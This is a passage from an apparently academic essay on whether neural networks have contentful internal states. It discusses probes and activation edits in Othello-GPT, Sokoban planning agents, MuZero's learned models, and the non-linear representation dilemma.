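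A little algebra shows why the choice of labels matters. Suppose the network stores a number r for each disc, which is 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. It also stores a number t, which is 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when r and t are equal. A linear probe for colour would compute ar + bt + c, with a, b and c fixed, and classify the disc as black when the result is positive.

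- For the two kinds of black disc, a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0. Adding these gives c > 0.
- For the two kinds of white disc, a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0. Adding these gives c < 0.

No weights satisfy both conditions, so a linear probe can't recover colour from these two numbers. A nonlinear probe can, because it can in effect multiply them. So the suspicion about the original probe was probably half right. The probe had to convert "mine" and "theirs" into black and white, but it didn't have to work out which discs had flipped.

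The discovery also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues added one fixed vector at each layer, pointing in the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", instead of adjusting the activations in many small steps. When they flipped discs, the average error fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the older method. When they erased discs, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02. These results make it much harder to attribute the edits' success to the probe, since the experimenters take only a direction from it.

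The state for D5 now needs a different description. After Black's opening, it means "D5 holds a disc of the player who is not to move", and the edit changes it to "D5 holds a disc of the player to move". This description explains the same moves as the old one, but the two differ on the next turn. If White replies at C4, the disc on D5 stays black but now belongs to the player to move, so the state should change, whereas a state that meant "black" would stay the same. The labels "mine" and "yours" are also slightly misleading, because the network predicts both players' moves rather than playing for one side.

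The relative content suits the task, because swapping all the colours and whose turn it is leaves the legal moves unchanged. Nanda and colleagues call it perfectly sensible in hindsight, but they take the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions". A person sees black and white discs on the board, and a researcher who tested only linear probes for those labels would have concluded that the network barely tracked the discs.

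The network might still contain a second copy of the board and use that instead of the one the probe reads. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), researchers removed the directions that a probe had used after one layer and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, no better than guessing among three labels, whereas the original had scored 99.4%. This makes a second linear copy in that layer unlikely, though it does not exclude a nonlinear one.

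Successful edits are only rough evidence of which direction the network uses, because an edit can work even when the experimenter has the direction only approximately right. In *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers trained networks on games with several variants of the rules. A probe trained on one variant could steer the network in another nearly as well as that variant's own probe, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) examines whether the directions for different squares share a common structure, and also uses edits to check that this structure affects the predicted moves.

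### How much of the board is easy to guess?

An accuracy of 75% sounds respectable until we ask how well someone could do without working out any flips. In October 2026, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposed comparing every probe with two reference points. The *floor* is the accuracy that a simple description of the input already allows, and the *ceiling* is the accuracy that the full input allows. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and what matters is how much of it the probe recovers:

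share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello the ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg trained classifiers on summaries of the moves that left out all flips. The fullest summary recorded whether anyone had played on a square, which player, and how long ago. After Black opens at C5, for example, a record without flips is right about every square except D5, which that move flips.

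| What the prediction uses | Black, white or empty | Mine, theirs or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| The square and the number of moves so far | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| The same, with the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| The same, with who placed each disc and when (the floor) | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe on Othello-GPT | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Nonlinear probe on Othello-GPT | 0.89 | 0.98 |

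We can thus predict 80% of the board without computing any flips. The linear probe for black and white falls below this baseline by 30% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The nonlinear probe for colour closes 45% of that gap, and the linear probe for mine and theirs closes 92%, so the evidence for the relative encoding remains strong after correcting for the baseline.

A control task shows whether a probe can learn almost any labels, while a floor shows whether a property is easy to guess from the input. The floor can also be used to measure one condition in the 2025 definition, which counts a world model as learned only if no comparably simple function recovers it from the input. In Othello-GPT, the flips are the part of the board that meets this condition.

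The figures depend on what we count as a simple description. A rule of thumb that guessed some of the flips would raise the floor and lower every share. But the probe scores are probably too low, because Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the earlier researchers had. Garg also notes that the method does not test whether the network uses what the probes read, so the evidence for use still comes from the edits.

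### Where reading and use come apart

Even in Othello-GPT, the board representation is not equally important throughout a game. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which a probe could read the whole board correctly with the first layer at which the right moves could be read off. From about the thirtieth move, the right moves could sometimes be read at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often towards the end. They suggest that late in a game, when most empty squares are legal moves, the network may have simpler ways to find legal moves. Edits to the board representation still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. Perhaps the early layers make a rough prediction and the later ones use the board representation to refine it.

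*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports a similar pattern. A linear probe could read the board even from a single-layer network, but in Othello-GPT the information affected the predictions only in certain layers and at certain stages of the game.

The gap is much wider in a study of chess. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves and fitted a linear probe for the board to each. They then played against the networks, choosing legal moves that made the probe's reading as wrong as possible. If a network relied on the board the probe read, these positions should have led it into illegal moves. A network trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 54% of these games, compared with 67% when the opposing moves were random and 97%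 when they were chosen specifically to cause illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the board the probe reads has no causal role in the predictions.

However, the study probed the last layer. In Othello-GPT, edits confined to the deepest layers also failed to change the moves, because the network had already done most of its computation by then. The chess networks may have used a representation of the board in earlier layers and retained traces of it in the last. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on probes alone, but weaker evidence that the networks had no usable representation of the board.

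### Seven other networks

The Othello-GPT experiments studied a single small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. They used some versions already trained on ordinary text and others that were not. When trained on the full set of random games, all of the models predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Prior training on text often made the models slower to learn the game.

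Yuan and Søgaard also asked the models for two moves in a row, which the original study had not done. This is harder because the second move depends on how the first changed the board. Error rates rose to between 3% and 6%, even with the full set of random games.

Their main innovation was to compare the models without using labels for the board. They looked for a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's. In one version of the test, they fitted this mapping without information about which activations came from the same position. After mapping, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 73% to 97%. They also found examples in which the squares with the most similar internal codes were neighbours on the board, although the input contains no information about which squares are adjacent.

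Yuan and Søgaard regard this as much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. It shows that success at the task does not depend on one network design, and the comparison avoids the risk of choosing misleading labels. But the compared models had trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, models with that much training still predicted illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time, so what they shared was not an accurate grasp of the legal moves. Two models can also resemble each other because they encode the same list of moves. Yuan and Søgaard did not edit any activations, so their study adds no evidence that the networks use what a probe can read.

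### Can the board state be wrong?

Othello-GPT meets two of the three conditions that Harding tests. It meets the information condition, most clearly for the relative encoding, and the edits show that it uses this information. The third condition is the possibility of error. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) interprets the experiments as evidence of an internal board that is accurate but imperfect. However, a mismatch between the probe and the board is not enough to show that the network misrepresents the board. The fault might lie in the probe, which also becomes less accurate late in the game, when the network may not need every square to predict a legal move.

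The edits provide a better case because they show that the network's board state can be wrong in a way that affects what the network does, at least when an experimenter causes the error. In the worked example, the edited state means that D5 belongs to the player to move, which is false in the actual game. If the network then predicts B5, the false content explains the illegal move.

The disc on C4 returned to its original colour one layer after the first edit because the later layers drew again on activations that the edit had not changed. This does not show that the network can detect such errors. The later layers would presumably have done the same if the edit had corrected a mistake, which would have restored the mistake.

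The network rarely predicts illegal moves without intervention, but Garg found that it does so more often after a pass. A player with no legal move has to pass, and the list of moves does not mark passes. The network predicted a legal move 99.94% of the time across all positions, but only 98.67% of the time after a pass. Because a pass breaks the usual alternation of turns, the network might sometimes reverse "mine" and "theirs" across the whole board. An experimenter could read the network's board in the cases where it predicted an illegal move and, if the two were reversed, swap them back. If the network then predicted a legal move, its original mistake would have been a misrepresentation that arose without an experimenter's intervention.

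## Do agents act on internal plans and predictions?

An agent's plan for pushing a box to a target differs from Othello-GPT's board state, which describes a position. The plan is more like the vacuum cleaner's state for its charging dock, which is satisfied when the robot reaches the dock and isn't false before then.

### Describing and directing

Shea calls the content of a board state *descriptive* and the content of a plan *directive*. Many internal states are both caused by inputs and causes of outputs, so these causal roles don't separate the two kinds of content. Shea instead asks how a state helps to explain the system's success at its task.

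- R has the directive content "produce C" if it contributes to success by bringing C about.
- R has the descriptive content "C obtains" if it contributes to success because C tends to hold when R is active, whether or not R causes C.

A plan is like the state that steers the vacuum cleaner towards its dock. That state would be pointless if the robot were already there, whereas the position state is useful only if the robot is already where the state places it. A plan contributes to success by producing the actions it specifies, so its condition of satisfaction is that the agent carries it out. When an agent carries out a bad plan completely and still fails, the fault usually lies in a descriptive state, namely a prediction about what the actions would achieve.

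A single state can have both directive and descriptive content. In one of Shea's examples, a motor command makes a person's right arm rise. Before any sensory feedback arrives, other parts of the motor system use the command as a sign that the arm is about to rise, and they tense muscles in the legs and pelvis to keep the body balanced. The command therefore directs the arm to rise and also describes it as about to rise.

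### A network that plays Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one against a wall can make a level unsolvable.

The network learned by *model-free* reinforcement learning: its designers gave it no model of the game and no procedure for searching through moves. Training made moves that led to reward more likely. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Each layer has 32 activations for each square, arranged in a grid that matches the board. Guez and colleagues, who introduced the design in 2019, believed that it planned, partly because it solves more levels when given extra time before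 its first move. But learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read two properties of each square:

- from which side the agent will next enter the square, if it ever does
- in which direction the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does

Neither property is visible on the board. The researchers could label a position only after watching the agent play the rest of the level.

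Some of these directions are easy to guess, since a box beside a target will often move onto it. Bush and colleagues therefore trained probes on the raw board for comparison, and the probes trained on the network's activations did far better. Adding the activations for the eight neighbouring squares made little difference to the activation probes, whereas adding the neighbouring squares improved the raw-board probes considerably. The network seems to store information about what will happen on each square in the activations for that square.

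When the researchers drew the probes' readings as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several grew at once. In one level, an obvious but blocked route appeared, and then a longer one replaced it. In another, the network changed which target it would push a box to.

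These are selected examples, but two measurements support them. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the readings increasingly matched what it went on to do. They also found, by comparing versions of the network saved during training, that the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the same stage as its plans became readable.

### Making the agent take the long way round

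To find out whether the agent acts on these states, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent took the short route. The researchers then edited the activations g for particular squares:

g′ = g + w

Here w is the vector that a probe learned for one of its labels. The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. In half of the levels the agent chose a route for itself, and in the other half it chose one for a box. As a control, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

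| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets, so the 56.2% for boxes in the first layer is fairly weak evidence. The results for the third layer are much stronger. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the edit also changed the arrows on squares they had not edited, which suggests the network had formed a new plan around the change.

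### Prediction or intention?

Probing alone cannot distinguish a prediction that the agent will push the box right from an intention to push it right, because an agent usually does what it intends, so both would get the same label. But when the state was edited, the agent did what the edited state specified. If the state were only a prediction, editing it would have made the prediction false and left the agent's behaviour unchanged. The network also solves levels by following such routes, so on Shea's account the state has directive content, such as "push the box right from here".

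The evidence was less clear for the agent's own movements. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied another network of the same design. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They then tested edits in ordinary difficult levels instead of specially built ones. Editing a box's direction changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any worked without obviously ruining the level. Editing the agent's own direction succeeded in only 7.1% and 20.7% of cases on the same two measures, although a probe could predict that direction fairly well.

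According to a later study of the circuit, the state for the agent's path affects its moves only when the agent isn't pushing a box. This explains the result better than the idea that the network merely predicts where the agent will walk. The 2024 experiment did not separate moves that push a box from moves that don't. In the levels that Bush and colleagues built for the agent's route, the agent had to walk to another part of the board, which is when the state should matter.

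Taufeeque and colleagues also found that when they stopped editing activations to favour a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. They had edited the activations for only one square at a time, so those for other squares still conflicted with the edit.

### The circuit behind the plans

The later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), showed that researchers can read the plan without a probe. A *channel* is one of a layer's 32 activations, taken across all the squares. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 hold parts of a route. In a channel for pushing right, for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box right when the box gets there.

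When the researchers erased what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Direct edits to the channels for the agent's path worked in 53.2% of cases, while earlier edits using probes had worked in 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

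They then examined the weights that connect the channels. Suppose a box stands several squares to the left of a target in an open row. The box and the target each activate the "right" channel near their own squares. Certain weights, the *plan extension kernels*, then copy the activation from square to square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two segments meet. A wall in the row produces a negative value, which the same weights carry back towards the box. This removes the activation along the route, so another route can form. If the channels for two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other and only the stronger one stays active.

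The weights copy "right" to the next square on the right because that is where a push to the right leaves the box. They encode a fact about how the game works, and the researchers call them part of a learned transition model. The network therefore has, in its weights, part of what a world model in the stronger sense requires. The activations hold the plan that the weights help to build, so a probe trained on activations would not find the rule itself. Knowing the rule also let the researchers extend the network's abilities. It had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they multiplied the extension weights by 1.4. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks.

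The circuit also suggests how the plan could also be a prediction. Besides choosing moves, the network estimates how much reward is still to come, and the training procedure uses this estimate to judge the moves. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably calculates the estimate by counting the squares on the planned routes. If so, the estimate relies on the planned pushes happening, much as the leg muscles rely on the command to raise the arm. The same activations would then both direct the pushes and predict them. The predictive content is a conjecture, whereas the evidence for the directive content comes from experiments.

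The two studies differ on whether the network compares plans. The 2024 study found no sign that it generates several plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value, though the researchers had low confidence in this conclusion. The 2025 study showed that two equally good routes were active together until one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the competing channels, both routes stayed active.

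Even so, the network does not seem to represent how long each route is. In training, it lost 0.1 points for every move, but the activations along a route don't weaken as the route gets longer. The agent's preference for short routes comes from the speed at which routes grow, since the two ends of a short route usually meet sooner. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. An explanation that credited the agent with a state meaning "this route is shorter" would correctly predict its usual behaviour but be wrong about the cause.

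### A rhyme chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar kind of planning in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before it had written any of the second line, its activations contained features for "rabbit" and "habit". It normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

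The edits changed the earlier words of the line as well as the last one, as we would expect if the state controls how the model composes the line rather than only predicting how it will end. The evidence is narrower than in Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the explanations in the Anthropic study hold for particular prompts, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input.

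### Simulators that designers build in

*General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that any sufficiently capable agent must contain a predictive model, but some agents have one because their designers put it there. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, is the best-known example. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe three learned functions:

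- The representation function turns the current situation into an internal state.
- The dynamics function takes an internal state and a possible action, and returns the next internal state and a predicted reward.
- The prediction function takes an internal state and returns a *value*, which is the total reward to expect from there, and a *policy*, which gives each action a probability.

Before each move, MuZero simulates many sequences of actions by applying the dynamics function repeatedly. At every point in a simulation, it follows the action with the highest score:

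score(a) = Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the value earlier simulations estimated for action a, and π(a) is the probability the policy gives it. N is the number of simulations that have taken some action from this point, N(a) is the number that took a, and c is about 1.25. After 100 simulations, an untried action gets a bonus of about 1.3 if the policy gives it a probability of 10%, but only 0.13 if the probability is 1%. MuZero then picks a real move, favouring the moves it has simulated most often.

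Dreamer, another family of systems, learns a model from recorded experience and then trains its policy by reinforcement learning on sequences the model generates, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains. When Dreamer acts, its policy responds to the current internal state without simulating what comes next. Its predictions therefore affect its behaviour through training, whereas MuZero's help to choose the next move directly.

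### What a model of reward leaves out

MuZero's training runs the model along a recorded sequence of actions and compares its predicted rewards, values and policies with targets from real play and from the search. It never requires the model to predict the next image or board. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner learned in this way and earned reward only for reaching its dock. Its model would have to track where the dock is, but it could leave out the colour of the carpet and any lamp that never gets in the way. If two situations call for the same actions and lead to the same rewards whatever the robot does, training does not require the model to distinguish them.

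Researchers call a model *value-equivalent* for a set of policies if it correctly predicts the value of each one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that such a model can be good enough for those policies and still fail as a model of the environment. DreamerV3, by contrast, has to reconstruct the current observation from its internal state, according to *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), so that state has to retain details such as a carpet or a lamp if the camera shows them. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) observes that training on reconstruction may preserve irrelevant detail, while training on reward may discard information the agent would need for another task.

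MuZero's model is limited even as a model of reward. Jinke He and colleagues trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the video game Breakout. They compared the rewards that the models predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those sequences would actually earn. The predictions were very accurate a step or two ahead but got worse over longer sequences, even when the actions came from the agent's own policy. They were also worse for actions that the agent was unlikely to take. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training gave very inaccurate predictions of how well the better policies that the same agents learned later would perform.

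He and colleagues then ran the search without guidance from the policy. With the learned model, this unguided search failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. It worked to some extent in the pole-balancing task, but much less well than with a perfect model. The policy seems to help partly by keeping the search among familiar actions, where the model's predictions are reliable. He and colleagues suspect that MuZero succeeds less because the model lets it plan ahead than because the model gives it a richer way to represent values and policies.

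The content of one of MuZero's imagined states is closer to a supposition that if the agent took a certain action, a certain reward would follow. The state does not describe the present situation or direct the agent to act, since MuZero never plays most of the sequences it simulates. Shea allows that states used in conditional reasoning may have this sort of content. Such a state is wrong if the action would earn a different reward, and the experiments show that this is common for unfamiliar actions. These errors can also explain bad moves, because the search uses the predictions to compare actions.

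### Changing an imagined future

A model can predict observations well without having a separate state for each feature of the situation. Suppose a scene contains two discs at positions p and q. A network could store p + q and p − q instead of p and q, and predict just as accurately. A linear probe could recover p in either case, so it would not show which pair the network stores.

In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) prove that sufficiently varied actions can rule out such mixtures. Their theorem covers networks that are trained to predict their own future internal states and discouraged from discarding information. If the scene has d underlying variables, the theorem requires 2d + 1 actions that affect those variables in sufficiently different ways. Each part of the learned state then corresponds to exactly one variable, although the order and scale may differ. A robot that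 could only watch the discs would not have this guarantee.

Researchers have to edit a simulator's internal states to find out what they do. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examined two learned simulators of the video games Pong and Breakout. Linear probes could read the state of the game almost as well as nonlinear ones, and editing the activations changed the simulators' predictions. But an edit that changes the next prediction might not lead to sensible later predictions. *RolloutFaith* (2026) lists several recent methods for evaluating world models and notes that none edits an internal state once and then follows the predictions the model makes by itself.

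Liu and Chen reported an experiment of that kind in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (August 2026). They trained recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, to predict the motion of two discs that bounce off each other and the walls. They wanted to see whether changing one disc's velocity in the network's state, which consisted of 192 numbers, would change the predicted motion accordingly.

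1. They recorded the network's state after a sequence of observations, and again after the same sequence with one disc's final velocity altered.
2. From 1,024 such pairs, they found the few directions that best captured the differences between the two states.
3. They fitted a simple formula that turned a requested change of velocity, together with the current situation, into an amount to add along each direction.
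4. In new cases, they made this addition once and let the network imagine the next 12 steps with no further input.

A coherent change keeps both discs' starting positions but alters their later positions, the timing of collisions and the velocities after them. Four directions were enough to produce such a change, but one or two were not, and Liu and Chen did not test three. They then applied the same procedure, without further adjustment, to three newly trained networks. Two passed in full, while the third fell short in cases without collisions, where 71% of its edits succeeded. Random changes of the same size failed in all three networks. The formula also worked for combined changes to a disc's horizontal and vertical velocity, although Liu and Chen had fitted it only to changes in one at a time.

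The same method failed for position. The imagined futures after a position edit were close to the correct ones, but so were the futures after a random edit or no edit, probably because the requested shifts were small. Edits aimed at the wrong disc also gave results too similar to those aimed at the right one. The network outputs the discs' positions at every step, so its state must contain information about them. Liu and Chen could read position from the state but could not show that their edits changed it as intended, though they don't rule out that other edits could.

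The experiment is limited evidence about learned contents because the networks received the discs' velocities as input and their training included futures with altered velocities. Also, no agent used the predictions to choose an action. The results do show that a state can represent a specific hypothetical velocity, and that the network can then compute its consequences.

In *Compact but Moving* (September 2026), Chen and Liu followed the edit through the network. After one step, at most 14% of the change (measured by its squared size) still lay along the original four directions. They then calculated where the network's dynamics would carry those directions, and the resulting directions accounted for at least 87% of the change. The pattern continued for all 12 steps and also appeared in a recurrent network of a different design. Restarting the network from the calculated change reproduced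 most of the edit's effect on the imagined future.

This complicates the search for vehicles. In these networks, the activations that carry a disc's altered velocity lie along different directions at each step, so no single direction represents it, although researchers often speak of "the direction" for a feature. A probe or an edit fitted at one step may miss these activations at the next, even though the network is still using the information. To identify the vehicle, researchers would need to know both the state's initial direction and how the network transforms the state over time.

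## Can one content be singled out from its rivals?

When an edit to Othello-GPT's board state changes its predicted moves as expected, the result fits the proposed content, but it might fit other contents equally well. Researchers can find almost any variable they look for if they have enough freedom in how they translate activations into variables. Even when they agree on a translation, they can describe a network's apparent mistake either as an error about one thing or as a correct response to something slightly different.

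### Finding any algorithm in a network

The network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand has two hidden units for each pair of inputs, which show whether that pair matches. If every input is 0 or 1, a different algorithm solves the same task. It checks whether the first input matches the third and whether the second matches the fourth, and answers "alike" if both match or neither does. Does the network also contain this algorithm's intermediate results?

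The network's first hidden layer discards information needed to tell whether the first and third input values match. The inputs (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) both produce the activations (0, 0, 1, 0), although those two values match in the first input and differ in the second.

Networks that learn from data usually keep more information about their inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if a network keeps enough, we can find any algorithm for its task in it. More exactly, there is always a mapping under which the algorithm correctly predicts the effects of interchange interventions, which give a variable the value it would have had on another input. The mapping may be as complicated as we like, and the theorem has five conditions:

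- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with strings of text or digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, with at least one to spare in every layer.
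- The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for large networks. They prove, for example, that if we ignore rounding, an untrained transformer (the type of network behind most language models) almost certainly meets the second condition. They acknowledge that the third can fail in theory.

To see how the proof works, suppose a layer has a different activation pattern for each of the 16 inputs, and we want to find the crosswise algorithm there. We can easily read the algorithm's variables, because the mapping can be a lookup table that lists the two crosswise results for each pattern. A spare variable holds the rest of the information about the input.

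Interventions are harder. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first and third inputs match but the second and fourth differ, so the answer is "not alike". If we change the second result to "match" and nothing else, the algorithm's answer becomes "alike", and the network's answer must change too. But the spare variable still records an input whose second and fourth members differ. This combination never occurs in a normal run, so we can assign it to an unused pattern of activations that makes the network answer "alike". The third condition guarantees that such patterns exist. Sutter and colleagues build their mapping one layer at a time and use the spare units to carry earlier results forward.

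The mapping therefore already contains the algorithm's answers. The network responds as the crosswise algorithm predicts only because we first worked out the prediction and then chose activations that would produce it.

### Perfect fits in untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that such mappings exist, but not that they can be found. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn mappings from examples. One kind matched variables to individual units, another to directions in activation space (a linear mapping), and a third to the outputs of a second, reversible network (a nonlinear mapping). They scored each by the share of interchange interventions in which the network's answer matched the algorithm's prediction.

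In a small network trained to compare pairs, the linear mappings fitted much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, while the nonlinear mappings fitted almost perfectly in every layer. A researcher who tried only the linear mappings might conclude that the network had finished comparing the individual pairs by the third layer. The most complicated of the nonlinear mappings scored over 80% even on an untrained network.

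The results for language models were more striking. In one kind of test sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and Kristi gives it to somebody. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested models of four sizes, and only the two larger ones learned the task. Yet a nonlinear mapping matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. Untrained models don't meet the theorem's fifth condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee these results.

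An untrained model has not learned who gives what to whom, so the perfect fit must be due to the mapping. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks exposed the same weakness in powerful probes. Interventions, which were meant to avoid this problem, do so only if the mapping is too weak to solve the task by itself.

The exception was an algorithm that copies the first input and then computes the answer in a single step. No mapping scored much above 50% on it, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their mapping network was too small. Such mappings seem to be very hard to learn only for this algorithm, although Geiger and colleagues take the experiments to show that they are very hard to learn in general.

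Philosophers had already discussed a cruder version of the problem. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a naive view of computation, almost any physical object performs almost any computation. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. If a program goes through the states A, B and A, we can give those labels to the rock's first three states and say that the rock has run the program. David Chalmers replied that separate parts of the object must correspond to separate parts of the computation, and that the causal relations among the object's parts must match those in the computation. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of the old argument because its mappings meet causal requirements of this kind. The theorem is also narrower, since it covers only algorithms for a task that the network already performs.

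### Restricting the mapping

The most common response is to allow only linear mappings, which can do little computation of their own. This restriction has some independent support, because later layers can easily use whatever a linear readout can extract. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear mapping's fit improved roughly in step with the model's performance, while the best nonlinear mapping fitted almost perfectly throughout training. They say this inclines them towards the linear mapping, but that they can't formally justify the preference. But linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task.

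The difficulty is that some networks store information nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Csordás and colleagues on small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, the direction of the activations encodes a symbol's identity, and their size encodes its position in the sequence. In a simplified version, A is stored along the first axis and B along the second. The activation for the second symbol in a sequence is a tenth the size of the activation for the first.

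| Sequence | Activations | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|
| B, B | (0, 1.1) | B |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) | A |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) | B |
| A, A | (1.1, 0) | A |

These four points lie on a straight line, and the second symbol alternates along it, so no linear readout can separate the As from the Bs. To read the second symbol, we have to identify the first one and subtract its contribution. The network needs the second symbol to repeat the sequence, so we would miss information it uses if we allowed only linear mappings.

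According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has found a clear case of information that only a nonlinear mapping can recover in a large language model trained on ordinary text. Some models place the days of the week on a circle, but a linear mapping can find the plane that contains the circle. Othello-GPT's board seemed to require a nonlinear probe until researchers relabelled the discs, after which a linear probe worked. Linear mappings are therefore a sensible first choice for language models. But the way these networks happen to store information doesn't show that a state needs a linear encoding to have content.

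Some researchers think even less freedom may be necessary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) argues that individual neurons in language models are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, and reports that steering a model with them works about as well as using trained methods. Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes more generally that a network's own mechanisms are the parts of it that people can understand. If they are right, fewer rival mappings will be worth considering. However, a neuron that is easy to describe need not correspond to a step in an algorithm. In the trained equality network, researchers found the steps only after rotating the activations.

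Another response is to allow nonlinear mappings but prefer simple ones. This would rule out the lookup table, but it leaves open how much accuracy we should give up for simplicity. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same debate about probes and never settled it. This response also needs a reason why simplicity should matter. If explaining a system means knowing how to control it, even a complicated mapping explains it, because it specifies which activations will produce each result.

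Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm that some mapping finds in it, but they think most of these implementations explain very little. Their example is a circuit that computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer from all four inputs. The circuit has no component for the second pair, but we can still work out whether that pair matches, because it does exactly when the other two results agree. To intervene on the comparison of a single pair, however, we may have to rewire the circuit instead of just changing a value. Many people would deny that the circuit really compares both pairs. Geiger and colleagues attribute this reaction to what we expect of a good explanation, above all that it should predict what a system will do in new cases.

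Experimenters can test whether a mapping meets that expectation. Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names. It worked on new sentences with the same names but fit poorly on sentences with other names, so the result depends on how new the test cases are. Linear mappings have done better on some tests of this kind. Geiger and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues used variables found with such mappings to predict how well models would handle altered tasks. One task was to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and the altered version gave the price in Turkish lira.

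New inputs can also distinguish the two algorithms for comparing pairs. For the input (2, 0, 1, 1), the original algorithm outputs "not alike" because only the second pair matches. The crosswise algorithm outputs "alike" because the first and third numbers differ and so do the second and fourth. The hand-built network outputs 0.02, which means "not alike".

Prediction is the most convincing of these requirements because an experiment can show that a mapping fails it. It doesn't guarantee that only one mapping will remain, since two may pass every test anyone has run. Our purposes also influence which new cases we test, and a deflationist such as Egan could take this as support for the view that content depends on those purposes. But once we have chosen the cases, our purposes don't affect whether the mapping predicts them correctly.

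### A mistake, or a different rule?

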